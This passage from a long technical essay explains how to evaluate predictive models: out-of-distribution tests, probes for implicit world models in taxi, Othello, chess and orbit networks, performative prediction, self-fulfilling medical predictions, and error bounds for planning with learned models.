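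People rarely know these percentages, but they can sometimes estimate them roughly by building and testing a model they know is inadequate. The networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones could not adequately forecast Category 5 storms, but they scored as well as the others on global weather. A good global score is therefore almost no evidence that a model can forecast such storms.

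The evaluator should then list the differences between the tested cases and the intended ones, and consider whether each could change how the inputs produce the outcome. Grote and colleagues treat robustness as relative to a stated range of changes and a tolerated loss of accuracy. If a developer calls a model "robust" without stating either, nobody can test the claim.

A failed test also needs interpreting. In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) imagine a model whose error rate rises after someone replaces a sensor. If recalibrating the sensor removes the errors, the fault was in the measurement, not the model. The two sets of heat records for 2022 raise the same problem, since the same forecast can count as a success in one and a false alarm in the other.

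A weather service on a coast that has never had a Category 5 storm, though other tropical coasts have, might consider using a model like FourCastNet. The single-basin experiment would be its most relevant evidence, and would support using the model to forecast a storm's path and whether it will intensify, but not its lowest pressure. If the service were worried about a storm stronger than any in the training data, the relevant evidence would be the failure of the networks trained without any strong cyclones.

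These two results may not hold for the newer models, which differ from FourCastNet in design and training. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining AI weather models without extreme events in the training data to see how much the models depend on those events. For a weather service without such results for its own model, Zhang and colleagues' advice to run physical and AI models in parallel is sensible, especially when the two disagree about a dangerous storm.

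## Testing whether the model has learned the structure of its domain

FourCastNet applied what it had learned from one ocean basin to another, apparently because tropical cyclones form the same way in both. Showing that a model has learned how its domain works would give an evaluator reason to expect good results on untested cases. A world model is a representation of a domain's states and how they change. People write some world models explicitly, such as the street map in a navigation program. A neural network trained only to make predictions may contain an implicit one, which an evaluator has to look for in the network's outputs or internal numbers.

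Many uses of a model don't require it to have learned the structure of its domain. A taxi company that wants directions between two addresses on an ordinary day needs routes that work, and it can test a sample of them directly. If drivers also need new directions whenever the police close a street, there are too many possible closures to sample well, so it would help to know whether all the model's routes fit one consistent map. The structure also matters to scientists who hope to learn something new about a domain by studying a model of it.

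### Why legal next steps are not enough

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider domains that can be described as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for every permitted step. In a board game, the states are positions and the steps are moves. In city navigation, a state is the current intersection and the destination, and the steps are turns. The models they test receive the steps so far and assign a probability to each possible next step, much as a language model does with words.

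Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether a model's most probable next step is legal. A model that permitted exactly the legal steps after every possible sequence would have captured the automaton's rules, but one that comes very close may have learned nothing. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. But a move is illegal only when its column is full, so on a board 1,000 rows high this model's predicted move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions.

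Their own test uses longer sequences of steps. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two states that really differ, some sequence of steps is legal from one and not from the other. Suppose column 3 has room for three more discs on one board and four on another, and every other column has plenty of room. Any three moves are legal on both boards, but dropping four discs into column 3 is legal only on the second.

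To measure compression, the evaluator takes pairs of sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model permits the same continuations after both. The score is the fraction of pairs for which it does. To measure distinction, the evaluator takes pairs that lead to different states and finds the continuations that are valid after one sequence but not the other. Recall is the fraction of these that the model also permits after only that sequence. Precision is the fraction of the continuations the model permits after only one sequence that are in fact valid after only that one. The uniform Connect-4 model permits the same continuations on every board, so its compression is perfect but its recall is zero.

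Neural networks give every step at least a tiny probability, so the evaluator also has to decide how probable a step must be to count as permitted. Vafa and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 1 percent.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The researchers applied the test to networks they had trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They took pickup and drop-off points from real rides and generated the turns between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network, with 89.3 million parameters, learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another, with 1.5 billion, learned from 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic. A third, also with 1.5 billion, learned from 91 million random walks.

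All three networks did very well on the older tests. Nearly 100 percent of the next turns they predicted were legal, and the researchers could recover the taxi's current intersection from the networks' internal numbers more than 90 percent of the time. The first network found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of addresses.

The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. A route counted as valid if it followed real streets to the destination.

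| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 directions. If the test routes were about as long, a 1 percent chance of an unexpected turn at each step would have changed at most a third of them, so a single such turn was apparently enough to make the first network fail in most cases. The network had learned good routes but not how to recover after leaving one. A company that tested only undisturbed trips would have missed this problem.

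Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes. They used real streets wherever possible but still had to add physically impossible ones, including some labelled northwest that ran east. For comparison, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate and drew a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just occasional mistakes by a system with an accurate map.

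Yet this network handled detours well. An evaluator who saw only its map, or its compression score of 0.50, might have rejected the one network of the three that the taxi company could use. Its advantage probably comes from training on random walks, which pass through intersections in ways that no sensible route does. Its size can't be the whole explanation, because the second network was just as large and did worse than the first. Distinction and the detour test itself were better guides to re-routing than compression was.

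### What a model does with a little new data

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits well enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later found laws that explained those orbits and applied to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned such laws. Because developers train a foundation model once and then adapt it to many tasks, the paper examines what the network learns from a small new task.

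Many different functions fit any small dataset. Those that a learning system tends to choose are its inductive bias. If a model has learned the states of a domain, it should tend to choose functions that depend on those states, and the researchers' inductive bias probe checks this in four steps:

1. The evaluator writes down the postulated states, for example the positions on a game board.
2. The evaluator creates many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. In the Othello experiments there were 100 datasets of 100 examples, and each board received an answer of 0 or 1 at random.
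3. The evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means continuing its training briefly on the new examples.
4. The evaluator compares the copies' answers on inputs that they have not seen.

Write φ(x) for the state that input x leads to and m(x) for the answer of a fine-tuned copy. Across all the copies, the evaluator estimates two quantities:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

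distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Two inputs in the same state should always get the same answer. Two inputs in different states should get the same answer only as often as random answers would match, so the researchers rescale both scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. For continuous quantities such as planetary positions, they compare distances between answers instead.

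Researchers trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, a solar system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. When they fine-tuned the network on simple functions of that state, it gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

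They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between planet and sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave the true state to a very simple method that copies from the two most similar examples, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times. The data and the search were therefore good enough to find it.

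A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the recorded positions contain almost no information about it, and the network arguably could not have known the masses. The researchers partly addressed this objection. In the search for a force law, they included two known values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, leaving only the effect of distance to be worked out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did poorly too.

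Another objection is that the network may be good enough for some purposes. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict these simulated orbits, because the simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another. A network that captured the ellipses but not the forces would be adequate for predicting positions. The experiment counts against using the network to calculate forces or discover new physical laws.

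Probe scores can mislead. On Othello, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when the researchers taught both to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the trained one reached 96 percent accuracy and the untrained one 75 percent. Across the different kinds of network, better probe scores were correlated with better learning of such tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, but there were only five kinds. Someone who plans to adapt a model to a particular task should also try it on a sample of that task.

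### Searching for an illegal move

Soundness is a less demanding standard than recovering all the rules. A model is sound if its next step is legal after every legal sequence, even if it would never take some of the legal steps. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests chess models for soundness by searching for counterexamples.

They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters on six collections of games, using four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the larger collections made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. In the attack, a program plays white against the network. For each of its legal moves, the program checks the probability the network would give to each illegal reply. It then plays the move that leads to the highest such probability. The program wins if the network makes an illegal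 move.

The researchers started 1,000 games against each network from ten-move openings taken from its training data. None of the networks was sound. The program won nearly every game against most of them, and 97 percent against a network trained on 10 million random games. That same network made an illegal reply in 67 percent of games when White's moves were chosen at random, so even a crude search would have revealed a problem that the ordinary score did not show.

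The program won only about 39 percent of games against a network trained on 16 million games between people, which made that network seem much safer. But people play sensible moves, so the network may have kept steering games back to familiar positions. When the researchers started games with 20 random legal moves, the program won 67 percent, and with 60 it won 86 percent. Some networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in their training data, though the rules of chess don't change at that point.

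The method needs only a way to check whether a step is legal, not a probability threshold or a list of states. One counterexample disproves soundness, but failing to find one proves little, because a better search might succeed. In the same experiments, an attack that chose the legal white move to which the network assigned the lowest probability was often much weaker.

Whether an illegal move matters depends on how the model is used. A chess website could check every move and ask the model for another when one is illegal. An unsound model would be more dangerous if it controlled equipment without such a check, or if opponents could study its probabilities to look for weak points.

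### Boards inside the network

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on transcripts that listed only the moves. They then used a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the board, but not that it uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal numbers to represent a board with one disc changed and check whether the predicted moves change to match. Balogh and Jelasity report that Li's group and two later groups argued from such tests that the board representation has a causal role, while other researchers found that the network's world model was fragmented.

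The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. They tested two Othello networks from Li's work, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both had done well on the older tests. The network trained on synthetic games also did well on compression and distinction, and it played almost perfectly after forced detours. The championship network did badly on both measures and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. So a network can learn much of a game's structure from moves alone, but whether it does depends heavily on which games it is trained on.

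The inductive bias probe gave a less favourable result for networks trained on 20 million games. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned such networks on new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. One network's reconstructions of the board often had discs wrong but left the legal moves unchanged. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes, in discussing this work, that different tests for a world model can lead to different conclusions. A network may track the board while it plays and still not rely on it when learning something else.

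In chess, Balogh and Jelasity found little connection between the board that a probe recovers and the move that a network makes. They chose white's moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. For networks trained on the larger collections, more than 80 percent of the illegal replies were illegal even on the probe's board, so the networks made these moves despite having the information needed to reject them. However, Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. A network could use the board in earlier layers to work out its move, so this result doesn't refute the Othello findings.

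### What competence implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must encode a predictive model of its environment. Their result lets us infer structure from behaviour without looking inside the network.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always has at least two possible actions. The probability P that an action in one state leads to another state does not change over time, and the agent can see the whole state. The agent's policy is a fixed rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal,

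P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best agent. Someone who can query the policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, and for n greater than 1 the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate comes from giving the system either-or goals. To find out how often a robot's push opens a sticky door, for instance, an evaluator could ask it to make the door open either at most k times in 100 pushes or more than k times. The robot must commit to one of these goals by pressing a button before it starts. A competent robot will usually choose the likelier result, so the evaluator can estimate the door's true rate without watching any pushes, by raising k from 0 to 100 and noting where the robot's choice switches.

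If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.075. If n is only 11, the bound rises to 0.24, so agents that succeed at longer goals must encode more accurate models. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times that probability, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that such agents need not learn rare transitions, which may be the ones that worry a safety evaluator.

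The theorem doesn't conflict with the taxi experiment, because it requires competence at sequences of goals, and a network that finds routes between addresses is competent at only one kind of goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need to encode any information about the transition probabilities to be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action.

The theorem's assumptions restrict its use more. It assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, but doctors can't see a patient's whole state, and the probabilities in a hospital change as treatments and patients do. The proof needs competence on only n particular goals, but an evaluator still has to establish that competence, and testing an agent on many long goals already takes much of the work that a direct test would. The theorem also doesn't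 imply that the agent uses the encoded model to plan.

The theorem also provides a method for extracting the model. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became competent at longer goals. An engineer who knew some of the true probabilities could compare them with the extracted ones. However, the researchers did not show that the method is practical for an environment as complex as a city.

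### From success to representation

Philosophers of science have long argued that the success of scientific predictions would be a miracle if the theories behind them were not at least approximately true. In *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel extend this reasoning to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They suggest that such systems succeed because they accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. They conclude only that if the argument works for scientific theories, a version of it works for AI.

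Predicting well, like passing an indirect test, is strong evidence that a model has learned the right structure only if most models without that structure would have failed. The chance that a successful model has the structure also depends on how common the structure is among all the models. Suppose 20 of 100 models have learned it. If 90 percent of those 20 predict well, and so do 60 percent of the other 80, only 18 of the 66 successful models have the structure.

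The experiments with taxis, orbits and chess, and the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found, suggest that models without the right structure often score well on ordinary tests. Succeeding after random detours is harder without something like a map, so it is better evidence that a model has learned the right structure.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show which aspects of the target the model represents. An orbit network, for example, may represent ellipses but not forces. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), a later version of the argument, makes a weaker claim, inferring only "quasi-representations", which are things inside a system that would count as representations if they were about something. Its example is the weather model GraphCast. The weaker claim avoids a dispute over whether a machine's internal states can be about anything, but an evaluator still has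 to find out which features of the weather the quasi-representations match.

Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" fits both the successes and the failures. He proposes that deep learning systems often capture real regularities, but in fragments that are each reliable within a limited range, rather than in a few general principles. The five different force laws look like such fragments. If Freeborn is right, it is more useful to ask which parts of the domain a model covers, and whether its intended uses stay within them, than to ask whether it has a world model.

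### Larger models and less orderly domains

Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny compared with commercial language models and were trained on a single domain. There is less evidence about larger models. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it accepted the same further statements after both sets in only 21 percent of cases. The best result, from a model with 110 billion parameters, was 53 percent.

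A year later, Vafa and colleagues tried a small force experiment with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these commercial models, and the full probe would have been expensive, so they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and asked it to predict the rest. They did not reveal that the numbers were forces. The task was solvable because the force within one solar system is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from its sun, and a single known value fixes the constant. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training text, so the models may have failed to recognize that it applied here. The experiment used only five solar systems and one style of prompt, so it can't establish whether this was the reason.

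All of these commercial models are more than a year old, and their successors may do better. A good score on reasoning problems would not show that a newer model has learned the structure of its domain, since GPT-4 scored perfectly on the complete puzzles. Someone evaluating a current model would have to run the tests again.

They would also need to know the domain's states. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests require someone to specify the world model in advance, and nobody can write an automaton for a hospital ward. But people can often specify part of the model. For the hospital that wants complete medication lists, the relevant state is the set of drugs a patient currently takes. An evaluator could write two discharge notes that describe the same treatment in a different order and check that the summaries list the same drugs. If the evaluator then adds a sentence in which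 a doctor stops one drug, that drug and no other should disappear from the summary. A program could then search through realistic notes for one whose summary leaves out a drug, and a pharmacist could judge whether the ward is ever likely to produce a similar note.

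## Testing a model whose outputs lead to action

When a model writes a discharge summary, a pharmacist can check it against the patient's prescriptions, because writing the summary does not change what the doctor prescribed. Other models help people decide who gets a hospital bed, a loan or an offer for their house. Acting on such a model's prediction can change the outcome it predicted, and can make an otherwise harmless error harmful. A model can therefore do well on every ordinary test of its predictions and still lead to bad decisions.

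### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how American researchers in the mid-1990s compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one set of records, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each patient. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients.

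The researchers had seen the danger in another model from the same project, which consisted of readable rules. One rule predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned.

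An example with invented numbers shows why an ordinary test would miss the problem. Suppose a hospital has always admitted everyone with pneumonia. Of its asthmatic patients, 5 percent die, but 25 percent would die at home. Of its patients without asthma, 10 percent die, and 12 percent would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts risks of 5 and 10 percent, and a held-out test confirms both. If the hospital then runs short of beds and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted risk, every 100 beds that go to patients without asthma instead of asthmatics prevent 2 deaths in the first group but lead to 20 more among the asthmatics.

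The model predicts P(death | x), the share of patients with features x who died under the care they received. To allocate beds, the hospital needs the effect of admission:

P(death | x, do(home)) − P(death | x, do(admit))

The word "do" means that someone sets the treatment rather than observing which treatment patients received. The effect is 20 percentage points for asthmatics and 2 for the others. More records from the same hospital would not show the effect for asthmatics, because no asthmatic in them stayed at home. If doctors had sent some asthmatics home, a developer could compare them with those treated in hospital, but the comparison would be fair only if the records included everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' chances. For example, doctors might have sent home only the asthmatics who looked well, without writing that down.

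Asthma may not be the only such feature. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a new, readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, it also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, get earlier or more aggressive care.

### How acting selects errors

Suppose a company offers to buy houses at whatever price its model estimates. As a percentage of each house's true value, the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 5 percent. Owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that value. Half of them accept, and the average error on the accepted offers is the mean of the positive half of the distribution:

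σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

The company therefore overpays by about 4 percent on average. A test on all the houses would correctly show that the model's average error is zero, but the owners reject every offer that is too low.

Lowering every offer by 4 percent of the house's value does not solve the problem. About 21 percent of owners still accept, all with houses the model overvalued by more than 4 percent, and the company overpays them by an average of 2.8 percent. Real owners know less than this, and many will take a lower price for a quick sale. If they accepted any offer above 94 percent of the true value, 88 percent would accept the original offers, and the average overpayment would be only 1.1 percent.

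Even without a well-informed seller, errors can accumulate when a system picks whichever option looks best. If ten options are equally good and the model's errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 7.7 percent too high on average. A system that compares thousands of plans is even more likely to choose one because the model overestimates it.

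Zillow, an American property website, may be a real example of selected errors. Through its Zillow Offers business, it bought houses using its own price forecasts, renovated them and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated.

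How much selection contributed is still disputed. Zillow had to forecast prices months ahead in the unusually volatile market of the pandemic, and a mistake about the whole market would have affected every house, whether or not its owner accepted Zillow's offer. Press reports also said that managers had raised offers to buy more houses, and that a shortage of workers had delayed renovations. An evaluator could separate selection from a mistake about the market by comparing the model's errors on the houses Zillow bought with its errors on houses whose owners refused its offer and soon sold to someone else. A mistake about the market would affect both groups similarly, but selection would make the errors worse for the houses Zillow bought.

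### Predictions that change their target

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

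PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model would not change if it were retrained on the data that results from its use, because no other model has a lower error on that data.

The difference shows up in their simplest example, adapted here to a bank instead of a coin, with invented numbers. Half of the applicants belong to a risky group and half to a safe group. The default rate in the risky group is 70 percent plus one-fifth of the amount by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50 percent. If the bank predicts 70 percent, 74 percent default. When it retrains the model and predicts 74 percent, 74.8 percent default. Further retraining brings both the prediction and the default rate to 75 percent, which is the stable point. The safe group follows the same formula with 30 percent in place of 70 percent,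 and both figures settle at 25 percent.

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, even though its own predictions have moved each group's default rate by 5 percentage points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that the data produced by using a stable predictor cannot refute it. To learn how the interest rate affects defaults, the bank would have to charge similar applicants different rates.

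The performatively optimal model predicts default rates of 83 and 17 percent for the two groups, but the true rates under that model are about 77 and 23 percent. Its mean squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because its exaggerated predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. Both models are judged by squared error, so neither is necessarily good for the bank or its borrowers.

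Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the measure of error is well behaved (smooth and strongly convex) and small changes in the model have small enough effects on the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that even a stable model can be far from optimal. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains that optimality is harder to certify than stability because data collected under one model generally do not show how another would perform after deployment.

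### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so under the new policy they get no radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

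Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second survive for six months. If the first group stops receiving radiotherapy, only 20 of them survive that long. Although 20 more patients die, the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

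A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent survived. If the hospital then retrained the model, it would correctly predict 20 percent and be performatively stable. The check would no longer detect the fault, even though these patients would keep dying at the same rate.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, it has been useless for that purpose. Either nobody's treatment changed, or treatment changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. A useful model should make some of its original predictions wrong. If a model predicts heart attacks and doctors respond with an effective drug, fewer of the flagged patients will have heart attacks than it predicted, and its AUROC may fall as well.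 A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUROC would be giving up a benefit.

In their simplified setting, a change in AUROC can show whether a policy helped, but only with knowledge of how the hospital treated patients before:

| New policy | If everyone received treatment before | If nobody received treatment before |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm |
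| Treat patients with a bad predicted outcome | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit |

These results assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the old policy treated everyone or no one. Few hospitals meet these conditions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for reviewing a model already deployed without a proper evaluation. The main point still holds, because one realistic example is enough to show that a rising AUROC can accompany harm.

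A self-fulfilling policy can also prevent doctors from noticing that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood. A model might exclude people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, because it predicts that fewer than 10 percent would survive. If ECMO later improved enough to save more of them, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That leaves less data to learn from, and the patients doctors treated despite a bad prediction may be unusual.

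### Planning with a learned model

Some systems use a model to plan many actions ahead. A warehouse robot might simulate several routes and take the one with the best simulated result. Even if the model predicts each step well, its errors can build up along the route.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, puts an upper bound on the total error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a system that moves between states and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Its value V is the total reward the system can expect from following it, where a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. The discount γ is less than 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it is also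 the largest possible value of V.

The lemma compares the same policy in the real environment and in the model, and it makes two assumptions about the model's errors. From every state, the model's expected reward must be within ε_R of the truth. The L1 distance between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all states, must also be at most ε_T. This distance runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for predictions with nothing in common. If V̂ is the policy's value in the model, then

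|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The horizon is squared in the second term. Suppose the model predicts rewards exactly and ε_T is 0.02, so the model puts at most 1 percent of the probability on the wrong next state.

| Effective horizon | Original bound, as a share of the largest possible value | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9% | 8% |
| 100 steps | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% |

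The original bound becomes absurd over long horizons because it lets the model misplace a fresh 1 percent of the total probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the true and predicted distributions still overlap. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which here is 90 percent after 10 steps and 37 percent after 100. From this they derive a tighter bound:

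|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

No better bound is possible under the same assumptions, because some cases reach it. In one such case, a machine runs forever and earns 1 at each step, while the model gives it a 1 percent chance of stopping permanently at each step. Many real errors do less damage. If the model puts a robot in the wrong corridor but both corridors lead to the loading bay, the simulated and real robots will soon be in the same place again. The bounds show how much a one-step test can guarantee, and the usual error may be much smaller.

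Planning can double the loss, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that the system chooses. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, the loss in this example is therefore guaranteed only to be at most 99.5 percent of the largest possible value, which rules out very little. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time because of this kind of growth with the horizon.

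The L1 distance also ignores how far apart two states are. If a model always predicts a robot's position one millimetre to the left of where it ends up, the true and predicted distributions do not overlap, so ε_T is 2 and the bound is useless. For predictable systems, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the lemma that measures errors by the distance between states. It assumes that the rewards and the policy change smoothly from state to state, and that small gaps between the real and simulated states do not grow too quickly. The second condition might hold for a robot rolling across a flat floor but not for one balancing on a single wheel.

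### Being right about what affects the plan

Because Lobel and Parr's bound is tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that any improvement must come from changing what developers train the model to do. One possibility is to train it only on what matters to the plan. Christopher Grimm and colleagues set out this idea in 2020 under the name value equivalence. For a given set of policies and a set of functions v that assign values to states, a model is value equivalent to the environment if both give the same result for

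expected reward now + γ × expected v(next state)

for every policy and every v in those sets.

Suppose the warehouse robot's model is always wrong about whether the lights are on but right about everything else. If the lights don't affect the robot or its rewards, the model gives every route its correct value. But its predicted next state is wrong at every step, so ε_T is 2, the worst possible score. DeepMind used a similar idea in MuZero, a system that plays board games and Atari video games. It trained MuZero's model to predict rewards, values and good moves, without requiring it to reproduce the board or the screen.

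*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how predicting everything can lead to the wrong decision. Two programs succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. Each also prints ten lines unrelated to success, and each line is a 1 with probability 0.1 for the first program and 0.9 for the second. A program's full record is these ten lines plus its outcome, with success recorded as a 1. A crude model must describe each program with one number, the probability that any entry in its record is a 1. The numbers that make the full records most probable are about 0.16 and 0.85, so the model always ranks the second program higher. If the same model were fitted to success alone, it would rank the first higher. A richer model could give success its own number, but real models also have limited capacity, and training them to reproduce every detail may use that capacity on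 the details that matter least.

The researchers also trained a model called ForeCritic to choose the better of two machine-learning programs without predicting how either would run. It chose correctly in 79.4 percent of 12,438 test pairs, compared with 53 to 62 percent for general-purpose language models. It was right 71.5 percent of the time when it had seen neither program in training. But before it was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs that the researchers had run, it was right only 54.5 percent of the time, so its advantage may come more from those examples than from skipping the prediction. All 26 tasks in the test also appeared in the training data.

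Choosing the program most likely to score highest may also be the wrong goal. Lee and colleagues describe one program that always scores 0.6 and another that scores 0.61 51 percent of the time and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, but its average score is 0.31.

Value equivalence fits Parker's view that a model needs only to be adequate for its purpose, but it makes the model less reusable. If the warehouse's operators later tell the robot to switch off unused lights, a model that was good enough before may no longer be. The evaluator has to know which goals and policies the developer had in mind, and repeat the tests when those goals or policies change.

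### The case against deciding by prediction

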